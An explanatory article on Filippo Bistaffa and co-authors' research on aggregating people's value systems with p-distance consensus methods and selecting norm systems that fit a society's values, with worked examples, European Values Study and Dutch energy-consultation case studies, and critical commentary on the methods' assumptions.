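# Filippo Bistaffa on combining people's values and choosing norms that fit them

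## Who is Filippo Bistaffa, and what problem does this work address?

Filippo Bistaffa is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), near Barcelona. He works on optimisation, the search for the best solution among many possible ones. With co-authors mostly in Spain and the Netherlands, he has applied it to disagreements about values, the moral objectives, such as fairness or security, by which people judge actions good or bad. A government that wants to respect the values of a whole population, or a company that wants its AI system to do so, has to decide what those values jointly recommend. Some of the methods Bistaffa and his colleagues have proposed merge many people's values into one compromise, and others pick the social rules that best fit the values a society already has.

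### Career and earlier work

Bistaffa received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Verona in April 2016. Alessandro Farinelli advised his thesis, *Constraint Optimisation Techniques for Real-World Applications*. He stayed at Verona for about another year, working on AI for sustainable commuting, then moved to IIIA-CSIC in June 2017 on a two-year Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship from the European Commission. His curriculum vitae (Bistaffa, 2019) gives these dates and lists Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar, later a co-author on the value papers, as the fellowship project's principal investigator. IIIA-CSIC's *Staff & Students* page now lists Bistaffa as a tenured scientist and also lists several of his co-authors on the value papers.

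The thesis deals with coalition formation, the task of splitting a set of agents (people, or programs acting for them) into the groups that work best together. Every possible group gets a score, for example what its members would pay for electricity if they bought it as one customer, and the aim is to find the split with the best total. This is hard because there are so many possible splits. Ten people can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 51 trillion. According to Bistaffa's summary of the thesis, earlier algorithms could handle a few tens of agents at most.

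He addressed this by using the fact that people often prefer to join up with people they know. If households buy energy only with others in their network of acquaintances, most groupings are ruled out. His algorithm merges groups along the links of the network in an order that would reach every permitted split exactly once, but it skips any branch whose highest possible total is no better than that of a split it has already found. For systems of more than 2,700 agents, it found groupings provably at least 88% as good as the best possible. He also applied the method to ridesharing, where each group was a car with a few seats and the passengers were connected through a social network. In tests using real location data and Twitter connections, it cut total travel costs by up to 36%. A companion algorithm then divided each car's costs so that passengers had little reason to leave for another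 arrangement.

At IIIA-CSIC he continued to work on ridesharing and took up team formation, publishing a 2019 paper with Ewa Andrejczuk and others on composing diverse teams. He has kept working on coalition formation, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists a paper of his on the topic from 2022, the same year as the first paper on combining values.

Bistaffa's work on values sets up problems in the same way as his earlier research. The main contribution of *A COP Model for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation* (Bistaffa and Farinelli, 2018) is to restate the grouping problem as a standard constraint optimisation problem, which a fast solver running on graphics processors can then solve. The value papers also restate their problem in a standard form. The task is to find a set of moral judgements and priorities to represent a group, minimising the total distance between that set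 and what each member thinks. In that form, the problem is a type of regression that existing solvers can handle.

The analogy is limited because, unlike the cost of a car journey, the distance between two people's moral outlooks exists only once somebody has decided how to measure it. A solver's answer can therefore be exactly right for the problem as posed and still be open to moral dispute.

Bistaffa's value papers also resemble his ridesharing work in who makes the choices. *Artificial intelligence fostering shared and sustainable mobility* (2023), an article he wrote with Pedro Meseguer and Rodríguez-Aguilar for Barcelona Metròpolis, describes a ridesharing simulator for city officials. In simulations using New York traffic data, ridesharing reduced traffic by 80% and carbon dioxide emissions by 70% when everyone took part, every seat was full and the environment was the top priority.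 When a fifth of vehicles took part and the environmental priority was at its lowest, the reductions were 15% and 8%. Officials choose the priorities and the program calculates the consequences; the researchers do not say which setting is right. The value papers divide the work in much the same way, but the setting is an ethical principle.

All of Bistaffa's work on values is joint, and the papers do not always show who did what. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024, in *Knowledge-Based Systems*) includes a contribution statement that credits Bistaffa with software, methodology, conceptualisation, and review and editing. Four of his seven co-authors, Roger Lera-Leri, Enrico Liscio, Maite López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, wrote the original draft. Funding came from several projects, including VALAWAI, under the European Union's Horizon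 Europe programme, and VAE, a Spanish project.

### The concepts, at a funeral

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), the first of the papers on combining values, briefly uses a funeral as an example. Everyone present cares about respect. The paper generalises broadly that in Western cultures wearing black promotes respect and failing to wear it demotes respect, while Asian cultures favour white. The mourners share a value but differ in their **value interpretation**, which is a person's judgement of how far each action promotes or demotes that value.

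To make this usable in a calculation, each person in the 2022 paper's method gives two numbers between −1 and 1 for each value and action. One rates doing the action and the other rates not doing it. Positive numbers mean promoting the value, and negative numbers mean demoting it. A mourner from the first tradition might rate wearing black at 0.8 for respect and not wearing it at −0.9. A mourner from the second might answer −0.5 and 0.3. (These figures are only an illustration; the original example has none.) Two numbers are necessary because the rating for not doing something is not always the opposite of the rating for doing it. Paying for a stranger's funeral is generous, but hardly anyone would blame a person for not paying. This way of judging acts and omissions comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm.

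People also differ in how much each value matters to them. If the funeral falls on a very hot day, two mourners may agree that a dark suit shows respect and that it restricts their freedom to dress as they like, but disagree about which matters more. A person's **value preferences** are how they rank or weigh values against each other. The 2022 paper records them as a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of values, where 0.5 means indifference. Someone who moderately prefers environmental protection to economic development, for instance, might have a preference of 0.75. Most earlier computational work used rankings, which give the order of a person's values but not the strength of each preference.

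In the 2024 article, a **value system** has four parts: a set of values relevant to the situation, a set of options to choose between, one person's interpretation of how the options bear on the values, and that person's preferences among the values. The "person" can also be an organisation or a country. Including the options ties a value system to a context, so someone's value system for dressing at funerals is no guide to their views on energy policy. Lera-Leri and colleagues argue that people do reason in this context-dependent way. For example, someone may put freedom above safety in general but reverse the order during a pandemic.

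The last term is **norm**, a social rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action, such as "Mourners must wear black." If an official asked the mourners only to rank their values, all of them might put respect first. The official could then conclude that they agree and enact a dress code that half of them find disrespectful. Several earlier definitions in computer science would have led to this mistake, because they described a value system as an ordering of values with no link to actions. Adding that link is probably the most important conceptual step in the 2022 paper, but it makes the method more demanding, since someone has to find out what each person thinks about every option under every value.

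### Whose values?

This work addresses a problem from the philosophy of AI called value alignment, which is how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that the problem's technical and normative sides are interrelated. The technical side is how to encode values in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative side is which values it would be right to encode, and here Gabriel most emphasizes that people hold many different beliefs about value.

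Gabriel thinks the central task for theorists is to find fair principles for alignment that people would endorse on reflection despite their widely varying moral beliefs, rather than to wait for one of those beliefs to be shown correct. Like Gabriel, who draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, Lera-Leri and his co-authors suppose that reasonable people can hold conflicting views about values without any of them having made a mistake. They call the task of aligning an AI system with such a group the pluralistic value alignment problem. They point out that most technical research had assumed a single value system, whether an individual's or a society's. That assumption fails in ordinary settings, such as public decisions about water management or medical teams whose members have different ethical outlooks.

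The papers Bistaffa co-wrote address a narrower question than Gabriel's. Gabriel wants principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. In the 2022 and 2024 papers, a decision-maker chooses a principle from a range running from utilitarian to egalitarian, and the method computes the resulting compromise. This is useful because the decision-maker can see what each principle would imply before committing to one. But the method gives no reason to think that the people affected would endorse the chosen principle, as Gabriel wants.

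### Three steps from behaviour to a compromise

Combining people's value systems requires first finding out what they are. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2023) describes the full process of getting from people's behaviour to a collective result, which it calls value inference and divides into three steps.

The first is to identify which values are relevant to the decision. Psychologists and ethicists have drawn up general lists of human values, but according to the 2023 paper, these are too generic for practical use, and experts usually compile them without involving the people concerned.

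The next step is to estimate how each person prioritises the values on the list. When asked directly, people tend to give hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. Actions alone are ambiguous, because the same choice can have several motives. Liscio and colleagues therefore want to use both what people do and the reasons they give for doing it.

The final step is aggregation, which combines the individual value systems into a single one computed to represent the group, called the consensus value system. "Consensus" is a technical term here and doesn't require anyone to have agreed to the result. At a funeral with equal numbers from each tradition, a compromise might rate black and white as roughly neutral, even though nobody there holds that view. The 2023 paper acknowledges this danger and suggests that some populations need several consensuses, one for each cluster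 of like-minded people. It notes that finding those clusters is a coalition formation problem and cites several works on this point, including a 2017 paper on forming coalitions that Bistaffa co-wrote at Verona.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) adopt the scheme's three steps in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* and write that, to their knowledge, only Lera-Leri and his co-authors had previously addressed the third. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value inference does not cover value learning, which means working out from human examples how well a decision accords with a value. The funeral example suggests why this gap matters. The mourners have identical priorities and disagree over interpretation, but the 2023 paper describes estimation mainly as a matter of priorities. Hernández-Sánchez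 and colleagues explicitly include interpretations when they restate the second step. Their formulation seems better and is closer to the 2022 and 2024 definitions of a value system.

The 2023 paper argues against leaving value inference to machines alone, because people's priorities among values are often implicit and hard to observe in their behaviour. In its example, a consultation on COVID-19 rules, the value system estimated for a participant called Amber is very different from the one computed for society. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the system may have misread her behaviour. If Amber denies that she differs from society at all, both may be fine and the aggregation may be at fault. The estimates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a software agent asks Amber for her reasons, explains how it arrived at its estimate, and helps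 her raise the matter with other participants. The paper holds that any resulting adjustment should not be fully automatic. The approach is a proposal with a worked example, and the paper reports no trial with real people.

That insistence on human involvement, which Bistaffa shares with seven co-authors, is one of the few general positions on AI he has put his name to. Another appears in the mobility article, which presents ridesharing as a small part of "AI for good" and links it to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. He does not appear to have published any separate statement on AI risk or governance.

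## How can a society's norms be chosen to fit its values?

Suppose a government knows its society's value system and has a list of norms it could enact. It has to consider the norms together, rather than score each one and keep the good ones, because some contradict each other and others overlap. Marc Serramia wrote his doctoral thesis on this problem, and had worked on it with Maite López-Sánchez, Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar and others for several years before Bistaffa co-authored one of their papers about it. Bistaffa is not an author of either 2018 conference paper described below.

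### Norms that can stand together

Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2018) use airport border control as their example in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*. One candidate norm permits all passengers to cross without formalities. Another requires everyone to register a passport, and others require everyone, only locals or only visitors to fill in a form with passport information.

Three kinds of relation limit which norms can go together. Two norms are mutually exclusive if they conflict, like free crossing and compulsory passport registration. They are substitutable if either could replace the other, like passport registration and the form. One norm generalises another if it applies to all the same cases and more, so a form for everyone makes a form for visitors redundant. A norm system is **sound** if it contains no conflicts or redundancy.

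Each norm then gets a number from −1 (fully demotes) to 1 (fully promotes) for each value, and the method turns the society's ranking of values into weights. A norm's value score is the weighted sum of its numbers, and a norm system's value score is the sum of its norms' scores. The other criteria are the system's cost and how many of the candidate norms it represents, since a general norm stands in for the specific ones it covers. The decision-maker sets a budget and decides how much each criterion matters.

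Finding the best sound norm system can be written as a linear program. Each norm has a variable that equals 1 if the norm is in the system and 0 if not, and a solver maximises the total score subject to constraints. For example, the variables for two mutually exclusive norms can add up to at most 1. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In tests on artificial problems, though, a commercial solver typically took about seven seconds for 1,000 norms and under four minutes for 5,000. That would be fast enough for the suggested use, a French website where citizens had made 1,411 proposals for legislation by November 2017.

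The airport example contains an error. When free movement ranks above safety and only values count, the paper reports that the best system combines free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors. But by the paper's scores, adding the form loses more on free movement than it gains on safety, so free crossing alone should be the best system.

The other 2018 paper, presented at the AIES conference on AI and ethics, was simpler. In it, according to Serramia's *Ethics in norm decision making* (2018), a norm either promoted a value or did not, and the values had to be ranked without ties.

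Serramia, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, proposed a method that needs only a ranking of the values and a list of which norms promote which values, with no scores from the decision-maker. It ranks the norms, then ranks whole norm systems by how many top-ranked norms they contain, using lower-ranked norms only to break ties.

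### From judging an action to scoring a norm

In the 2018 method, the decision-maker supplies the figures for how far each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) derives those figures from judgements about actions. Bistaffa is one of the article's eight authors.

The running example is a street where people on their way somewhere find litter. One candidate norm permits them to kick it aside, another requires them to bin any litter in their way, and a third requires them to bin all the litter they see. The relevant values are civility and timeliness, and this society puts civility first.

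The first step is to judge each action under each value with two numbers, as in the funeral example: α⁺ for doing the action and α⁻ for not doing it. The article adds the condition that α⁺ × α⁻ ≤ 0, so that under a single value an action can't be good both to do and to skip. For civility, binning litter that is in the way gets 0.8 and skipping it gets 0, since the litter belongs to someone else. For timeliness, binning it gets −0.5 and skipping it gets 0.5.

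The second step turns these judgements into a norm's promotion of the value:

- Obliging the action: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- Permitting it: k × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- Prohibiting it: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

An obligation promotes a value to the extent that the action is good to do and bad to skip, and a prohibition has the opposite effect. For example, obliging people to bin the litter in their way scores (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4 for civility and (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5 for timeliness. The decision-maker also chooses a fraction k between 0 and 1, and the lower k is, the less permissions count. The method allows other formulas, provided that they are coherent. For instance, if permitting an action promotes a value, prohibiting it must not promote that value too.

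The third step is to weight the values and add up. The lowest-ranked value has a weight of 1, and each value above it has 1 plus the sum of all the weights below, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The authors say that there is no universal rule for this and offer theirs as an example. The alignment of a norm system Ω is then

alignment(Ω) = Σ promotion(v, n) × weight(v), summed over every norm n in Ω and every value v.

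If civility is set to 2 and timeliness to 1, the duty to bin litter in one's way scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The duty to bin all visible litter scores 0, and permission to kick it aside scores −1 (with k set to 1).

The last step is the optimisation, which has the same form as in 2018 but leaves out costs, representation and substitutability. The three litter norms are mutually exclusive, so the solver picks the one with the highest score, which is the duty to bin litter in one's path.

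That answer depends heavily on the list of candidates. The list has no norm prohibiting people from kicking litter aside, but by the same formulas such a norm would score 1, more than any of the three. The winning norm is also a little odd, because it requires an act that the example treats as neutral to skip. Serramia's thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), has a second formula for good but optional acts, which philosophers call supererogatory. Under that formula, permitting such an act scores higher than requiring it, and the duty to bin the litter would score 0 for civility and −0.5 overall. The 2023 article uses only the simpler formula.

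### How much depends on the weights

This simplified example uses a weighted sum with invented figures to show how value preferences affect the choice of norms. Three norms, A, B and C, affect safety and freedom, and A and C cannot both be chosen.

| Norm | Safety | Freedom | Score if safety weighs 0.6 and freedom 0.4 | Score if safety weighs 0.4 and freedom 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
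| B | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.9 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

With safety's weight at 0.6, A and B together score 0.54 and beat B and C, which score 0.50. With the weights swapped, B and C win by 0.70 to 0.26. B is in the best system in both cases, but lowering safety's weight from 0.60 to 0.58 is enough to replace A with C.

The thesis has a similar result for a variant of the litter example. If civility comes first, the best system prohibits throwing litter aside and permits binning it. If timeliness comes first, the best system requires people to throw the litter out of their way, even though it might hit someone. If the two values rank equally, the best system permits throwing it aside when nobody is near.

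So the solver's answer is only as good as the value preferences it uses, which the method takes as given. The aggregation methods in the next section compute these preferences from many people's views. In *Value-aligned AI*, an article on the lessons of this work, Serramia, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar defend this assumption by arguing that a society's rules should reflect its own moral values. That is a reason to use the society's preferences rather than the official's, but it doesn't help an official who is unsure whether to give safety a weight of 0.60 or 0.58.

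### Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic

The 2023 article applies the method to survey answers from the 2017 European Values Study. Each candidate norm permits or prohibits either adoption by same-sex couples or divorce when it is justified. The two values are religion and permissiveness.

In each country, Serramia and colleagues set the weight of religion to the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness to the remaining share. They took the judgements from two other questions, whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified, and rescaled the answers to run from −1 to 1. They used the religious respondents' answers as the judgements based on religion, and everyone else's as the judgements based on permissiveness. The survey had no questions about *not* adopting or *not* divorcing,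 so they assumed that those judgements were the exact opposites of the ones for adopting and divorcing.

| Country | Weight of religion | Adoption: religious / other respondents | Divorce: religious / other respondents | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.64 / −0.58 | −0.33 / −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
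| Czech Republic | 0.22 | −0.09 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Prohibiting an action has the same score as permitting it, but with the opposite sign. The method therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The recommendation depends only on the sign of the score, so 0.07 and 0.70 both lead to permission.

The authors conclude that value judgements are needed as well as value preferences, and that the choice of norms is sensitive to the value system. The figures support the first point well. Swedes and Czechs both put permissiveness first, yet religious Swedes are much more favourable to both actions than religious Czechs. But value preferences make little difference here. The two groups lean the same way on both questions in Sweden and Albania, and on divorce in the Czech Republic, so no change in the weights could alter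 those recommendations. Only the Czech result on adoption depends on the weights, and the weight on religion would have to rise from 0.22 to more than 0.57 to reverse it.

The case study has a more basic problem. Multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the population and adding the results gives, apart from missing answers, the average for the whole population. The scores in the last two columns are therefore just national averages of the survey answers, and a government could have reached the same recommendations without mentioning values. The authors call the study a proof of concept and leave a thorough discussion of its assumptions out of the article. The study does show that the arithmetic can be done on real data. A harder test would estimate people's values from one set of questions and check the recommended norms against another.

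### Can values be scored and added?

The method also assumes that promotion can be put in numbers. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues concede that these numbers are hard to find and can bias the selection. In the three-norm example, changing A's score on freedom from −0.5 to −0.6 would produce a tie, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show which figure is right. The 2023 article partly addresses this problem by using numbers for actions, which people may find easier to judge than norms and which surveys sometimes ask them to judge. But it needs two numbers for every action under every value, and in the case study the authors had to assume half of them.

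Another assumption is that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Norm A reduces freedom considerably but is still chosen because it adds more safety. The 2023 article lists this among its limitations, calling the approach "inherently utilitarian", and offers no remedy. *Value-aligned AI* says that the scoring method is not a strict version of consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter morally, because its scores come from support for values and not from weighing the consequences of actions. That seems right about where the scores come from, but the method still lets a gain on one value offset a loss on another.

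The Albanian result shows why this matters. The score does not include any right that a couple would keep regardless of what the majority thought of them. The authors expect policy-makers to list only norms that would be acceptable individually, so a government could protect such a right by leaving the prohibition off the list. That protection would depend on whoever draws up the list before the calculation starts.

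The assumption the authors themselves have criticised most is that the effects of norms add up. Because the weights double with each rank, one norm that fully promotes the top value outweighs one that fully promotes every value below it (if there are no ties). But several norms that promote a lower value can together outweigh one that promotes the top value. In the 2020 paper's version of the airport example, the society ranks free movement above safety. Free crossing scores 2, but three safety checks score 1 each, so the checks win with a total of 3. The thesis calls this a failure to reward excellence, since many mediocre norms can displace a very good one.

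The 2020 method avoids this result, and *Value-aligned AI* recommends qualitative methods for that reason. Its three authors nonetheless all used addition in the 2023 article with Bistaffa. The qualitative method also has drawbacks. Its 2020 version ignores demotion, though the thesis later added labels for degrees of promotion and demotion. The number of norms also still affects the choice. If free movement and safety rank equally, the method picks the three safety checks because three norms outnumber one.

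Neither method accounts for norms that partly duplicate or reinforce each other. A passport check and a security check may each make an airport safer, but the second may add little once the first is in place. The relations between norms cover only the extreme case, in which certain norms must never appear together. A solver could handle a bonus or penalty for each pair of norms, but someone would have to supply those values, and 1,000 candidate norms make 499,500 pairs.

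## How are many value systems combined into one?

A government that wants its norms to fit its society's values needs a single value system to represent that society. Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a way to compute one in 2022 and extended it in a 2024 article. The method performs the aggregation step of value inference. It finds the value system with the smallest total distance from everybody's own, so the result depends heavily on how it measures distance.

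### Measuring disagreement

For this purpose a value system is a list of numbers, such as a person's rating of an action under a value. Each number is an entry. A **residual** is the gap between one entry of a person's value system and the same entry of the consensus. The **p-distance** combines all the residuals into one figure:

U_p = ( Σ wᵢ × |Tᵢ[j] − T_S[j]|^p )^(1/p), summed over every person i and every entry j.

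Tᵢ[j] is person i's figure for entry j, T_S[j] is the consensus figure, and wᵢ is the person's social weight. The decision-maker chooses p, which can be any number from 1 upwards. If p is 1, a residual of 0.8 counts as much as four residuals of 0.2. If p is 2, the formula squares each residual, so one of 0.8 counts as much as sixteen of 0.2. If p is ∞, the distance is the largest residual.

The formula comes from research on group decisions. González-Pachón and Romero (1999), in *Distance-based consensus methods*, looked for a compromise between rankings by minimising either the total disagreement or the largest single disagreement. In *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016), they derived three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a p-distance. Lera-Leri and his co-authors therefore call p the "ethical principle", with p = 1 as utilitarian and p = ∞ as egalitarian.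 They leave out the Marxian principle, which requires everyone to be equally far from the consensus, because such a consensus often doesn't exist. The earlier technique worked only for p = 1 and p = ∞, while the new one also covers the values in between.

### A worked example

Suppose five residents with equal social weights rate cycling in a park under the value of safety. Four give it 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the fifth gives it −0.9.

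| p | Consensus | Sum of residuals | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (the median) | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 (the mean) | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 3.12 | 1.06 |
| ∞ | −0.05 (midway between the extremes) | 3.75 | 0.85 |

At p = 1, the dissenter's rating matters only because it is below the answer, which would still be 0.6 if that rating were 0.4 instead of −0.9. At p = ∞, only the highest and lowest ratings matter, and the two in the middle could be anything between them without changing the answer.

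The combined rating for cycling also changes from positive to slightly negative between p = 7 and p = 8. If the ratings for *not* cycling are the exact opposites of those for cycling, the norm formulas in the previous section would favour permitting cycling at p = 1 and prohibiting it at p = ∞, although four of the five residents think cycling promotes safety.

### What "egalitarian" means here

The egalitarian setting limits the largest gap between any person and the consensus on a single entry, rather than any person's total disagreement. It therefore gives priority to someone who is 0.6 away on one entry and agrees on everything else over someone who is 0.5 away on each of ten entries, a total disagreement of 5.

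Earlier work by Linares and Romero (2002), *Aggregation of preferences in an environmental economics context*, used the other measure. It combined the priorities of regulators, academics, electricity companies and environmentalists for Spain's electricity supply. Minimising total disagreement left the environmentalists with 69% of it, mainly because they cared far more than the others about radioactive waste. The alternative was to add up each group's residuals over all five criteria and make the largest of those sums as small as possible. This seems closer to what most people mean by protecting the worst-off group.

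Social weights also stop mattering at p = ∞, however unequal they are, because the formula leaves them outside the power p. *A general approach for computing a consensus in group decision making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2023) instead raises each weight to the power p along with the residual, so the weights still matter at p = ∞. Whether a large country counts for more than a small one under the egalitarian principle therefore depends on where the weights go in the formula, a choice the papers do not defend on ethical grounds.

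### Interpretations and preferences separately

The method runs the calculation twice, once for value interpretations and once for value preferences. The decision-maker may use a different p for each. Both runs assume that everyone has the same lists of values and options.

Averaging ratings and priorities separately can lose information. Suppose Ana cares only about health, and thinks that cycling in the park fully promotes health (1) and fully demotes safety (−1). Ben cares only about safety, and thinks that cycling there fully promotes safety (1), because it keeps bicycles off the road, and fully demotes health (−1), because it scares off walkers. If each person's ratings are multiplied by their own priorities, both give cycling a score of 1. But at p = 2, the ratings average to 0 for each value and the priorities average to equal weights, so the consensus score is 0, which means indifference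 to cycling even though both people favour it.

### Finding the minimum

Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that each run is equivalent to a standard regression problem:

minimise ‖Ax − b‖_p

The unknown x is the consensus, written as a column of numbers. The column b stacks everyone's entries, and the matrix A repeats the consensus once per person, so Ax − b lists all the gaps. In the cycling example, A is a column of five 1s and b is the five ratings. If social weights differ, each person's rows in A and b are multiplied by wᵢ^(1/p). The double bars mean raising the size of each gap to the power p, adding the results and taking the pth root, which gives the p-distance.

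The solution method depends on p. For p = 1 and p = ∞, the problem is a linear program, like the norm-selection problem but without the yes-or-no variables. For p = 2, the solution is the weighted mean. For other values, the papers use iteratively reweighted least squares. This method starts from the mean, gives each person a temporary weight equal to their residual raised to the power p − 2, takes the weighted mean, and repeats.

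The basic version of that procedure can fail. With p = 3 in the cycling example, it alternates forever between 0.36 and −0.09 and never reaches the right answer of 0.16. Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019), in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*, fixed this by adding a little to every temporary weight and searching along each proposed step for the best place to stop. ("Norm" in their title is a mathematical term unrelated to social norms.) In their tests, problems with 1,000 rows and 850 unknowns took at most about 2.5 seconds, even with p = 50.

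Both value papers say this algorithm is guaranteed to converge for any p. The proof by Adil and colleagues covers finite p of 2 or more, so it doesn't apply when p is between 1 and 2. No consensus in the value papers' tables uses a p in that range.

The regression form is also more general than these case studies require. For any finite p, the best figure for one entry doesn't depend on the figures for the others, so the problem splits into separate problems with one unknown each, which a simple search could solve. The regression form would be useful if the consensus had to satisfy linear constraints linking its entries, which the algorithm can handle.

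### Thirty-four European countries

Both papers test the method on data from the European Values Study, treating each of 34 countries as one individual. Each country's value system is based on the same three survey questions as the norm study in the previous section. Religious respondents' answers represent religiosity, and everyone else's represent permissiveness.

With social weights proportional to population, Lera-Leri and colleagues obtain these results in the 2024 article:

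| p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption: religiosity / permissiveness | Divorce: religiosity / permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 / 0.187 | 0.123 / 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 / 0.059 | 0.111 / 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 / 0.015 | 0.080 / 0.364 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 / −0.077 | 0.027 / 0.159 |

A preference above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness, so the ranking changes from permissiveness first at p = 2 to religiosity first at p = 3. At p = 1, the weight of populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain puts permissiveness first. At p = ∞, the preference is midway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it. If all countries have equal weight, the preference rises from 0.504 to 0.580 as p increases, so religiosity comes first at every p reported.

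The choice of p can change the recommended norm even before the ranking reverses. If these figures go into the norm-scoring method from the previous section, with the value preferences as weights, permitting adoption by same-sex couples scores 0.11 at p = 1 and −0.03 at p = 2, so the recommendation would change from permitting it to prohibiting it. Permitting divorce scores above zero in all four rows.

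The authors say that the egalitarian end favours the minority, but the minority here is an outlying country. Moving the consensus towards Georgia's national figure moves it away from a minority within Georgia, the roughly 6% of respondents who did not call religion important.

The 2022 paper presents its study only as an illustration of the method, not as a source of realistic insights about European values. That caution is justified, especially because of how the preferences are built. A country where 60% of people call religion important gets a preference of 0.6, as if it were one person with a mild leaning, even though it may contain two groups with strong and opposite views.

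### A Dutch consultation on energy

The 2024 article adds a case with individual people. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices in writing. One policy had the municipality take the lead, another left energy to residents, and a third left it to the market. The consultation's designers found five values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, preserving nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

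Luciano Siebert and colleagues had already developed a method for estimating each participant's value system from these answers. It starts with a table of which values are relevant to which policies, and corrects the table where a person's explanations conflict with it. A value's importance to that person is the total number of points they gave to the policies it is relevant to. Somebody who gave 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies, and considered cost-effectiveness relevant to all four, would have a cost-effectiveness score of 100. The method then ranks the values by score, using the written explanations to help break ties.

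Combining the rankings of 795 participants, all with equal weight, gave these average-like positions, where 1 is the top:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
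| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the paper, differences of up to 0.05 count as ties. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness comes first, nature second, and the other three tie. At p = ∞, all five values tie. Ten participants are enough to cause this five-way tie, whatever the other 785 prefer, if for each value one of the ten puts it first and another puts it last.

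As p goes from 1 to infinity, the largest residual in the rankings falls from 3 places to 2, and the mean residual rises by up to 8%. But the resulting egalitarian consensus no longer ranks anything above anything else, a drawback that these figures don't show.

The results are worse for the value interpretations, where each participant's entry is 1 if they consider a value relevant to a policy and 0 if not. No value was relevant to any one policy for more than half of the participants, so at p = 1 the consensus is 0 for every value-policy pair. At p = ∞ it is 0.5 for every pair, because at least one participant answered 1 and at least one answered 0. An official couldn't use either result to work out which policy serves which value.

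Only the intermediate settings are informative. At p = 2, the consensus is the percentage of participants who made each link. For example, 45.2% linked leadership to the municipality taking the lead, and 39.6% linked self-determination to residents doing it themselves. These percentages are useful, but an official could get them by counting. The problem comes partly from the yes-or-no data, and graded ratings like the European ones would avoid the all-zero result.

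### Choosing p

The authors offer decision-makers a procedure for choosing p:

1. Compute the consensus for a range of values of p, and plot how far each one is from the utilitarian consensus and from the egalitarian one.
2. Find the transition point, where the two distances are equal. Values of p below it lean utilitarian and values above it lean egalitarian. Also find the limit point, beyond which raising p makes little further difference.
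3. Do this for both interpretations and preferences, and compare the results. Any p between the two transition points is in a mixed zone, where it leans utilitarian for one and egalitarian for the other.

They also suggest looking at the residuals, to judge whether a smaller maximum is worth a larger mean.

The transition and limit points depend on the data. In the Dutch case, both transition points are near 3, and the limit points are 13 for the rankings and 15 for the interpretations. In the European case with population weights, both transition points are between 2 and 3, and the limit points are 6 for preferences and 7 for judgements. In the 2022 paper's example of a mixed zone, p = 2.5 leans egalitarian for the European judgements and slightly utilitarian for the preferences.

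This procedure helps officials interpret p, since the number 3 means nothing to most of them, and it shows that the same p can shift the result in different directions on different data. It helps less with choosing p. An official who has seen the European table can choose p = 2 to put permissiveness first or p = 3 to put religiosity first. Committing to a principle before seeing the results would prevent officials from choosing p this way, but the procedure starts by plotting the results.

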